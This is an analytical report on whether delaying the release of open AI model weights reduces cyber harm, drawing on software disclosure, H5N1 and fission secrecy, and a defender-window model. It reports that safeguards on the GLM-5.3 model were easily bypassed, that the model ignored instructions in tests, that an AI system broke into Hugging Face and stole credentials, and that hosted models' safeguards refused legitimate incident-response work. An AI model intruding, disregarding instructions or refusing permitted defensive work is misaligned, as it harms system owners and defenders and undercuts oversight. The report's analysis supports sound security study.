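On 17 September CAISI published a test in which it rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but added that defenders could also benefit.

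Anthropic sells a competing model and had chosen the opposite release policy, so it had reasons to stress the difference. But its result directly tests one of Z.ai's stated purposes. If strengthening the safeguards was a reason for the hold, either two weeks was not enough or Z.ai didn't use the time well.

In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

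DeepLearning.AI had suggested in its August article that the alarm might be greater than the threat, because Kimi K3 had never run arbitrary code in the government institutes' test. Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. This was only part of an attack, since an attacker would still need to get people to visit the page, but Kimi K3's results had given little reason to expect this capability.

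### Whether the delays reduced harm

Showing that a delay reduced harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the developer had published immediately. GPT-2 comes closest to allowing this comparison. For 75 days in 2019, the public had OpenGPT-2 but not OpenAI's largest model. No wave of misuse followed, either then or after OpenAI released its own version. This suggests that the earlier part of the delay prevented little misuse that outsiders could have detected.

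The releases of AlphaFold 3, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 can't be used to show that delay reduces harm, because nobody has identified serious harm from any of these models after release. The benefit of delaying gpt-oss was that OpenAI could have cancelled the release if the tests had gone badly. That option was valuable in July 2025 even though OpenAI didn't need it, just as a medical test can be worth doing when the result is normal.

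The evidence of a benefit is strongest for Project Glasswing, because defenders found and repaired specific flaws while the model was restricted. People disagree about how much damage those flaws would have caused. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little sign that much had changed.

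The calm that Lambert observed in September is weak evidence of what would have happened in April. When GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months, and attackers who used the new model against Firefox faced a browser with 271 fewer flaws. Some of the calm may have been due to the delay. But by November, Anthropic knew of patches for only one in eight of the flaws it had reported, so repairs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

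The calm ended later in October, when researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but admitted being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. A surge in disclosures may mean that attackers have better tools, or that defenders are finding flaws that had existed for years, and both groups could have been using GLM-5.3.

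There is no way to tell whether GLM-5.3's two-week hold had an effect. Any effect would have been small next to everything else that happened in those months, and the one record that might have shown it has no published count for the day the hold ended. Z.ai could still make a rough comparison possible by publishing the date maintainers fixed each flaw in its ledger. Researchers could then check whether attackers later exploited flaws still open on 28 August more often than similar flaws fixed during the hold.

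## Delayed disclosure in software security, biology and physics

AI developers have delayed the release of only a handful of prominent models. For decades, people who find software flaws have waited before publishing them, and they have kept much better records. Biologists and physicists have also held back results they thought were dangerous. In these older cases, it is easier to see how long the secrets lasted and how people used the delay.

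### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day deadline

A researcher who publishes a software flaw warns the software's users but also tells attackers where to look. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher first reports the flaw privately to the company or project that makes the software (the vendor) and publishes the details later, usually once there is a patch. Traditionally, the vendor decided how long the delay lasted.

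Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, explains why it stopped letting vendors decide when flaws were disclosed. Its researchers had let vendors decide for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. The team therefore began giving vendors 90 days, after which it would publish the details with or without a patch.

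In February 2015, the team began giving 14 extra days to vendors who were about to finish a patch. From then until July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (about 85 percent) within 90 days and another 238 in the extra time, bringing the total to 97 percent. The team disclosed the other 60 without a patch. There is no comparison group of flaws reported without a deadline, but the improvement over the earlier record is large.

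Project Zero argues that publishing the few unfixed flaws does little harm, because a typical report describes only one part of an attack and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually find another flaw.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. From 2021, Project Zero waited 30 days after a patch came out before publishing details. In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a vendor releases a patch on day 47 and the details come out on day 77. Even 30 days can be too short when one company's code is part of another's product. Willis (2025) describes chip makers that had finished a fix that device sellers had not yet passed on to users.

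### How long a vendor should get

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how a deadline changes a vendor's behavior. The vendor chooses when to release a patch, and a public body chooses when to disclose the flaw. Developing the patch faster costs the vendor more, but taking longer gives attackers more time to find the flaw independently and attack users before the patch arrives. The vendor bears only part of the damage from these attacks, so it usually takes longer than would be best for everyone.

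To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a patch made in 60 days costs $3.6 million, and halving the time doubles the cost. Each day adds a 0.1 percent chance that attackers find the flaw. Once they have it, they do $1 million of damage a day, and the vendor bears an eighth of that.

By day 60 there is a 6 percent chance that attackers know about the flaw, so waiting another day causes $60,000 of damage on average. The vendor saves about the same amount by taking the extra day, which makes day 60 the best release date overall. But the vendor bears only $7,500 of that damage, so without a deadline it would wait until day 120 to release the patch.

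Suppose the public body promises to publish the details on day 60. From then on, attackers certainly know about the flaw, and each further day without a patch costs the vendor $125,000, about twice what it saves by waiting a day. The vendor therefore has the patch ready on day 60.

If rediscovery becomes eight times as likely, the best date for everyone moves from day 60 to day 30. But working that fast is so expensive that a vendor given a 30-day deadline would choose to miss it and release the patch on about day 42, leaving users exposed for 12 days to attackers who had read the details. With these figures, the best deadline is about 42 days. Faster rediscovery is a reason to shorten deadlines, but only to the point where vendors will still meet them.

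Arora and colleagues also found that giving a vendor longer doesn't always produce a better patch.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

AI has made rediscovery much more likely. Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and attackers have similar tools. AI models can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret for 30 days after the patch no longer protects people who are slow to install it.

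On 13 November the team dropped those 30 days, along with the 14 extra days for vendors who were about to finish. It now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, with a few exceptions, such as flaws that attackers are already using. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team is phasing in the change because vendors warned that some might stop trying to meet a deadline they couldn't manage, much like the vendor in the example that patches on day 42 regardless.

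Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a running list of the team's reports, shows roughly how much faster vendors will have to work. By 3 November, vendors had resolved 57 of the flaws reported in 2026. They resolved 36 of these within 60 days and only 19 within 30 days. Six more flaws were still unfixed past their deadlines.

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no figures.

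Some people doubt that even short embargoes still work. In April a contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) wrote of being tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with AI, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. The Decoder describes a case that supports this view. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributions for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it, before any distribution had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

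### The DNS flaw of 2008

Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as google.com into the numerical addresses computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to fake websites or intercept their email. The flaw was in the design of DNS itself, so nearly every company that made DNS software had to fix its product.

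Kaminsky told a few experts, who met secretly at Microsoft on 31 March. They agreed on a partial fix that would hide the exact nature of the flaw, and that vendors would release it simultaneously. CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, then contacted about 150 vendors. The vendors released their patches on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for 30 days, until he could explain it at a conference in early August.

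The details came out after 13 days. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), the researcher Halvar Flake thought silence was more harmful than speculation. He read some basic material, including the German Wikipedia article on DNS, and published a guess. The security company Matasano, which knew the answer, then posted a full explanation. CircleID reported that its principal, Thomas Ptacek, apologized and said the company had posted it by mistake, but copies had already spread.

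Estimates of how much patching people had done by then depend on what each researcher measured:

- Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, a study for CERT, found that 70 percent of home users' machines were vulnerable a few days after the patch and 47 percent after the first weekend, with little improvement the following week. Among a group of servers, the share started at 62 percent and had fallen to roughly half by the time of the leak.
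- Kaminsky offered an online test. According to VentureBeat, 86 percent of visitors failed it just after 8 July, and more than half still failed after the leak.
- In Austria, more than two thirds of the DNS servers that look up addresses for users were unpatched on 24 July, as Lendl and Kaplan (2008), in *Patching Nameservers*, reported.

Working attack code appeared two days after the leak, and Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July, while people were still installing the patch. Most of those who would install it had done so within a month, which suggests that the planned 30-day delay would have been about right. A longer delay would have helped little. *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds* (Prince, 2008) reported in November on a survey that found about a quarter of DNS servers still lacked the protection.

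The details of the flaw stayed secret for 14 weeks while the public didn't know it existed, but for only 13 days after Kaminsky announced it. Schneier argued in *The DNS Vulnerability* that too many people knew the details for them to stay secret, and that others were clever enough to guess them. The secrecy also slowed patching, because administrators couldn't judge for themselves whether the danger justified changing an essential system with a patch that caused trouble with some firewalls. Ptacek publicly doubted that the flaw was serious until Kaminsky explained it to him privately.

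### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are processor flaws that can let a program read other programs' data. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, told the chip companies Intel, AMD and ARM about them in June 2017. Several other teams later found the same problem and joined the embargo, according to Communications of the ACM. Project Zero allowed far more than its usual 90 days before disclosure because the repairs involved chips, operating systems and cloud services. The companies planned to announce the flaws together on 9 January 2018.

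On 2 January the news site The Register published a story about the problem. Google (2018) published its account the next day because press reports and speculation had increased the risk of attacks. The embargo had lasted 216 days and ended only six days early. Willison (2018) notes that the main public clue came from the Linux project, whose programmers had to apply their patches in the open. One observer recognized the signs of a security fix being rushed to meet a deadline.

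There seems to be no overall patch rate for the day of the leak, but some groups were much better prepared than others. Google had already updated its own systems. Within days, all the major cloud companies had patched what they could, according to *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors* (Schneier, 2018). But an engineer told All About Circuits that many other companies were still testing unfinished patches because they had expected another week.

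Microsoft released a Windows patch but, according to TechTarget, withheld it from computers whose antivirus software might stop them from starting up. WeLiveSecurity (2018) reported that Intel later asked customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made machines reboot. Spectre had no complete patch because the problem came from the way nearly all modern processors gain speed.

The seven-month delay mostly helped the companies inside the embargo, which had time to protect cloud services with millions of customers. Smaller companies outside it started work only on the day attackers learned of the flaws.

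### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might start spreading through the air between mammals. Supporters expected the work to help public health, for instance by making it easier to spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared someone could use it to start a pandemic.

In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the papers without certain experimental details, according to the National Academies. The journals' decision depended largely on whether the US government could set up a way for legitimate researchers to get the missing details quickly, according to Science Chronicle (2016). On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in research on H5N1 transmission to allow international discussion.

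The board asked for secrecy after Fouchier had already described the study in broad terms at a conference in Malta. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* (2012) reports that the board also learned of other work on H5N1 transmission that was close to publication. Removing details from two papers would have done little if a third group had published something similar.

In February a meeting at the World Health Organization called for a plan to explain the research and calm public fears. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* (2012) reported that the papers would probably appear within months. Richards's *Bird Flu Papers to Publish* reported that the board reviewed revised versions at the end of March and recommended publishing both. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in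 June.

The pause in research lasted about a year instead of 60 days. Scientists and governments used it mainly to argue about rules and review laboratory safety, and the US government introduced a policy for overseeing this kind of research. Eight months in, Fouchier, Kawaoka and a colleague argued that there had been enough time for these reviews and the experiments should resume, according to Medical News Today. Governments and laboratories had better rules when the research restarted, but nobody had used the delay to remove the danger, since no vaccine or treatment was only a few months from being ready.

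### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, the reaction could sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted researchers outside the dictatorships to share their results privately instead of publishing them in journals. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts what happened next, drawing on the participants' papers and interviews.

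Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first request with "Nuts!" He thought that a chain reaction was unlikely and that scientists had a basic duty to publish. In March he reluctantly accepted a majority decision to delay Columbia's papers. Leading British physicists also supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that everyone would stick to an agreement promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. If his group waited while others published, it might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The group had also read a mistaken American press report that seemed to show the secret was already out. On 22 April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus releases. By then Columbia had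 given up on secrecy.

The French paper helped persuade scientists in Britain and Germany to warn their governments, and may have done the same in the Soviet Union. Weart judges that Szilard's attempt very nearly succeeded and then "failed disastrously".

In 1940 secrecy worked better. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him to keep the finding secret, but Columbia's George Pegram persuaded him to agree. Szilard also got Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed towards plutonium, which America used in one of the bombs it later dropped. In June two physicists in Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen the connection. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit set up a committee to review fission papers before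 publication, and within weeks it controlled all American work on the subject.

The German physicists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Weart thinks publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some later historians think the secrecy mattered less, because German researchers came to suspect that impurities had spoiled their measurement, and the army still judged heavy water cheaper than very pure graphite. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who inferred that America had a nuclear program when well-known names disappeared from its journals.

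### Why some secrets lasted longer

| Case | Who knew during the delay | Specific fix | Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS, 2008 | Experts and about 150 vendors | A patch for most of the danger | A good guess within two weeks of the announcement |
| Meltdown and Spectre | Chip, software and cloud companies, and several research teams | Partial | Several teams within months |
| H5N1 papers | Two research groups, journals, reviewers and officials | None | Similar work close to publication |
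| Fission, 1939 | Physicists in a few countries | None | Paris and New York within weeks of each other |
| Carbon result, 1940 | A small circle of American physicists | None | German physicists tried and got it wrong |

The number of people who knew mattered less than one might expect. Hundreds of people kept the processor flaws secret for seven months, while Szilard's plan failed because Joliot's small group in Paris refused to join. The companies in the processor embargo all wanted time to protect their products, but Joliot's group expected to lose money and credit by waiting. An AI company might similarly lose users to a rival that publishes first.

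When there was a specific fix, people knew how to use the delay and could tell when they had finished. In 2008 each vendor knew which software to change, and outsiders could count the patched machines. The H5N1 researchers could only discuss and review, so there was no obvious way to tell when the pause had achieved its purpose.

Rediscovery limited almost every delay. The carbon result stayed secret partly because of a German mistake, which Szilard and his colleagues couldn't have counted on.

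### What is different about model weights

Patching individual flaws does not remove a released model's general capabilities. Even if vendors repaired every flaw a model had found before its release, including all those in Z.ai's ledger, attackers could still use it to find flaws in newer software. They could also fine-tune it for tasks nobody had tested. Because no single fix covers all these uses, developers cannot use a patch rate to judge when the weights are safe to publish.

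A disclosure deadline works by pressuring a vendor that can fix the problem. If an AI developer announces that it will publish weights in 90 days, the risk is spread across thousands of software makers, and none of them can remove it alone. Many won't know which part of their code the model will help attackers break. In the terms of Arora and colleagues, each bears a tiny share of the damage, so it has much less reason to hurry than if it had received a report about its own product.

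Publishing weights can also do more harm than publishing a flaw. Project Zero could justify disclosing unfixed flaws partly because attackers still needed a lot of skilled work to exploit them. A model that is good at building attacks can do much of that work for every published flaw.

However, rediscovery takes longer for a model than for a software flaw. Kaminsky needed 20 seconds to explain the DNS flaw to another expert, and one blog post revealed it to everyone. Nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from a hint, so a rival has to train its own model, and open-weight developers have recently taken 4 to 7 months to match the hacking ability of closed models. A two-week or two-month delay is therefore less likely to fail through rediscovery than an embargo on a software flaw, provided no rival is already close to publishing a comparable model.

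The H5N1 and fission cases are closer to model weights in one way, because they involved knowledge that had many uses and could not be patched. A developer could use a delay to settle rules before the next model arrives, as the flu researchers used theirs to settle rules. But the 1940 fission secrecy was indefinite. Breit told journal editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, but he set no date. Keeping the carbon result secret would have been much less useful if he had promised to release it in 90 days.

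## Whether defenders can use the time

A developer that delays releasing its weights can give selected defenders access to the model first, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing and Z.ai did during its two-week hold on GLM-5.3. In an open letter, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, described a narrow "defenders' window" in which to strengthen security before AI-powered attacks became more sophisticated. Otto (2026) reported on the letter in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* on 27 August 2026, the day before Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights.

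Access to a model protects people only if defenders use it to find flaws, write patches and get people to install them before attackers have an equally good tool. Arora and colleagues earlier modeled a similar race between a vendor writing a patch and attackers rediscovering the flaw. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies the same structure to AI models, with a substitute model in place of the rediscovered flaw.

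### The race between protection and a substitute

Commey describes a defender window with three numbers:

- μ is the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection.
- λ is the rate at which capable adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminal groups, find a substitute.
- τ is the length of the window in years.

Both rates are per year, so μ = 2 means defenders take six months on average. The rate λ covers every route to a substitute, including theft, leaks, distillation and other companies' releases. If the routes are independent, their rates add. An adversary with a rate of 0.5 through theft and 1.5 through other companies' releases has a total rate of 2 and waits six months on average.

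Commey assumes that both waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of finishing in the next week stays the same however long the wait has already lasted. The chance that protection comes before both the substitute and the end of the window is then:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversary if the window never closed. The part in parentheses is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

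| Defenders' rate (μ) | Adversaries' rate (λ) | Window (τ) | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (two years on average) | 4 (three months) | One year | 11% |
| 2.5 (about five months) | 0.95 (about a year) | One year | 70% |
| 2.5 (about five months) | 0.95 (about a year) | Two weeks | 9% |

The top row is Commey's own example of a window that seems generous but achieves little. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or one in nine, and the second part is close to 1 because somebody almost always finishes within a year. Extending the window forever would raise the chance only from 11.0 to 11.1 percent.

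The other rows use Commey's baseline rates. At these rates, defenders would win a race with no time limit 72 percent of the time, and a one-year window would give them most of that chance. In two weeks, there is only a 12 percent chance that either side finishes, so defenders have a 9 percent chance of winning. A 90-day window would raise that to 42 percent.

When the window is this short, the adversary's speed (λ) hardly matters. Halving it leaves the two-week figure at 9 percent, while doubling the defenders' speed (μ) raises the figure to 17 percent. A developer planning a two-week hold would therefore gain more by helping defenders work faster than by making its model harder to copy.

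The exponential assumption can understate defenders' chances in a long window and overstate them in a short one. It makes a substitute as likely to arrive in the first week as in the twentieth, if none has arrived before then, although a rival usually needs months to train one. Suppose the substitute always took exactly five months, near the middle of AISI's measured range for hacking. With μ = 2.5, a one-year window would then succeed 65 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent under Commey's formula with the same average wait. For a two-week window, the assumption probably overstates defenders' chances, because it includes some chance that they finish on the first day, before anyone could have tested a patch.

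Commey also treats protection as a single event, but thousands of organizations install thousands of patches, and a patch that arrives the day after the weights are released still prevents later attacks. On the other hand, the formula leaves out patches that don't work and early recipients who leak the model.

### Why restriction can favor capable adversaries

Most defenders never get early access. Commey gives a separate rate to these defenders, who include volunteer programmers, hospitals and small companies. If a developer keeps its model restricted, they need a substitute just as attackers do, but they often have fewer ways to get one than a spy agency that can steal weights or an organized criminal group that can buy access through a middleman.

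At Commey's starting rates, capable adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. After a year of restriction, the adversaries have a 61 percent chance of having the capability and the defenders 50 percent. Immediate release would have raised both to 100 percent, so restriction held back the defenders more, lowering their chance by 50 percentage points compared with 39 for the adversaries.

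Commey proves that if a model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, immediate release adds more capability to defenders whenever adversaries find substitutes faster. If defenders find substitutes faster, release adds more to adversaries, about 3.7 times as much over a year with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders. Adversaries can also gain more when they are the faster side, if the model is useful enough to them. With rates of 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, release adds slightly more to adversaries if the model is five times as useful to them.

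The proof assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently, which is doubtful. When Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model, both groups can download it on the same day. Adversaries get a substitute first only through private routes, such as theft or secret training, so the effect is probably weaker when open-weight models follow closed ones within a few months.

The case against withholding a model's weights is strongest when the adversary already has a good substitute. If a state has trained or stolen an equally capable model, withholding another one doesn't hinder it and may deprive defenders of a tool. Commey concludes that restriction then makes sense only if it prevents enough other harm, such as misuse by less capable attackers, to outweigh what defenders lose.

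### Comparing four release policies

Commey judges whether release is better overall by adding up each policy's benefits to society, then subtracting the harm from attacks and opportunistic misuse and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Commey ran this calculation with 2,048 combinations of values for its 13 uncertain inputs and counted how often each policy came out best.

| Policy | What the developer does | Share of settings in which it wins |
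|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with refusals trained in | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders access, then publishes | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and offers hosted or vetted access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once with few safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the range Commey chose for each input. Controlled access wins 7.7 percent of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones, where it almost ties with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent. The shares are also not probabilities that a policy is right, because Commey spread the 2,048 combinations evenly across the ranges without evidence that the real values are equally likely to fall anywhere within them. The defender-first window won in 642 settings, but in 118 of those it was practically level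 with the next policy.

Whether controlled access wins depends on several inputs. It wins in 2.5 percent of the settings in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent in the highest quarter. Its share falls from 25.3 to 12.9 percent as adversaries go from slow to fast at finding substitutes. Raising the assumed benefits of openness has a larger effect than faster substitution, cutting the share from 31.5 to 6.5 percent. Knowing how fast adversaries can find substitutes is therefore not enough to identify the winner, which also depends on how much opportunistic misuse there would be and how much benefit openness would bring.

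At Commey's starting values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. Commey advises against treating that as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allowed. Commey also starts from the assumption that safeguards built into published weights deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. The figure could be lower, since simple techniques usually got past the safeguards in Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, though some casual users may give up at the first refusal. A lower figure would make immediate release with safeguards less attractive.

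### How quickly organizations patch

Nobody has measured μ for a delayed AI model. The closest evidence comes from security flaws that attackers are already using, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists in a public catalog. These should be the flaws that organizations fix fastest.

For its yearly report on data breaches, the telecommunications company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations in 2025. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the median time to patch one of the listed flaws completely was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI is unlikely to explain the decline.

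In Qualys's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) attributes slow patching to the workload. The number of cases, counting every occurrence of a flaw listed by CISA, grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organizations fixed more cases than ever in 2025, but 35 percent were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27 percent in 2024. Abbasi also gives a median repair time of nine days. This apparently measures something different from Verizon's 43 days, perhaps the time to fix one case instead of every copy of a flaw in an organization. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can keep up. Qualys sells security software, so it benefits from that conclusion. Verizon's report also relies partly on more than a billion patching records from Qualys, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

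At Commey's starting rate for selected defenders, 2.5 a year, the median time from getting the model to having protection in place is about 101 days. If installation takes 43 of those days, defenders have about 58 to find the flaw and write the patch. That is plausible for a well-staffed company like Mozilla but looks optimistic for open-source projects, since by November Anthropic had heard of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to them.

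A two-week hold would end before the typical organization in Verizon's study had finished installing a patch, even if the patch were ready on the first day.

Attackers have been much quicker. Mandiant, Google's security company, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attackers started using a flaw on average a week before its patch came out. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and those that attackers discovered first pull it down, so attackers are not a week ahead on every flaw. Kutscher still attributes most of the year's successful break-ins to ordinary human and system failures, not to AI.

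A delay could help defenders find flaws before attackers do, because defenders can search with a model that attackers don't have. But attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch, so defenders need to fix flaws in the right order as well as quickly.

In June 2026, CISA told federal civilian agencies to patch the most urgent flaws within three days. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists the four criteria for urgency: whether the flaw is exposed to the internet, whether it is in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate an attack on it, and how much control they would gain. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency CISA examined, only 1 percent of flaws needed patching within three days, and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. If other organizations are similar, two weeks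 might be enough to fix the most dangerous flaws, provided defenders already know which ones they are.

### Gold Eagle

AI models have sharply increased the number of bug reports, and programmers have to work out which reports are correct, which describe the same flaw and which to deal with first. In July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to help with this, which President Trump's June executive order had called for. The Treasury Department leads it, with CISA and the Department of War.

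Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and tells government and infrastructure companies which patches matter most. In principle, it could raise μ for many defenders at once. A hospital that can't read thousands of reports could install the few patches Gold Eagle recommends, and two agencies would not waste a short window scanning the same program.

A month after the launch, the experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that the clearinghouse could work at the necessary scale. Reports go through a system run by Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center, which contacted about 150 vendors about the DNS flaw in 2008. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who heads Luta Security, thinks the center has too few analysts for a program of this size.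 Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months, longer than either of the waits that Z.ai and Moonshot imposed last summer.

Moussouris also worries that collecting so many unpatched flaws in one database would let an intruder learn about all of them in a single break-in. Participation is voluntary, and most researchers will probably keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, sees no need for a new body and would instead restore the staff and partnerships that CISA has lost.

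The experts were more hopeful about what happens after someone writes a patch. The government knows which systems foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it can tell operators which patches to install first. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, considers this an important job for government. Chainguard, the Linux Foundation, and IBM with Red Hat each have a coordination project. By September, companies could choose among federal, state and private channels, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide to them.

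The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures for repairs. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately, because otherwise nobody would ever know whether the clearinghouse had helped. Developers that run defender windows need a baseline too. Z.ai's ledger shows how hard it is to judge a hold without one.

### When safeguards stop the defenders

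The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that defenders can have access to capable models and still be unable to use them. An AI system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the platform's servers, then gathered credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible.

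Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. Its staff first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said this was because the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reported that the first model Hugging Face tried came from a leading American AI company, which Hugging Face did not name.

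The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. AI agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys, in hours rather than the days such work usually takes. Running the model locally also kept the credentials and attack data inside the company.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 exactly a month before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. With a 90-day delay, the weights would not yet have been available. Hugging Face could have tried an older open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, and might have managed almost as well. Commey points out that nobody ran the same analysis with different models, so GLM-5.2's contribution is uncertain. Nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work or how long exceptions take to get.

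Hugging Face has an interest in this account because it hosts open-weight models, but it said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it.

Publishing weights is only one way to provide such a model. Commey suggests that a developer could give an infrastructure operator a private copy to run on its own systems, or offer identified emergency workers a hosted version with fewer restrictions and log what they do. The private copy would keep confidential data in the operator's hands, but its weights would be more likely to leak. For a delayed release, the developer would have to set up these arrangements before the window opens, because defenders could otherwise lose much of it trying to get their requests past a filter.

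### What everyone else loses

Any delay also keeps the model from people outside cybersecurity. The guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that keeping open-weight models less capable than closed ones leaves users, businesses and researchers dependent on a few large companies.

Part of the objection is that a delay limits who can check a model. With the weights, an auditor or regulator can look for hidden failures before relying on a model, and a business can process private data without sending it to the developer. People who know a particular job can also adapt the model to it. By August 2025, people had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. During a delay, researchers who need the weights depend on the developer for early access, and a company might be slow to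 give it to someone whose findings could embarrass the company.

How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. If every leading developer publishes each model's weights two weeks after offering the model to customers, the public is always two weeks behind, which is a minor loss. With a one-year delay, the public stays a year behind even though every model is eventually published, and people who study the latest models or build products on them remain dependent on the companies that hold the weights.

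Commercial interests can distort the decision in either direction. Commey notes that a company selling hosted access profits from a restriction whether or not the restriction protects anyone, but a company may also publish a model to damage a competitor's sales while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

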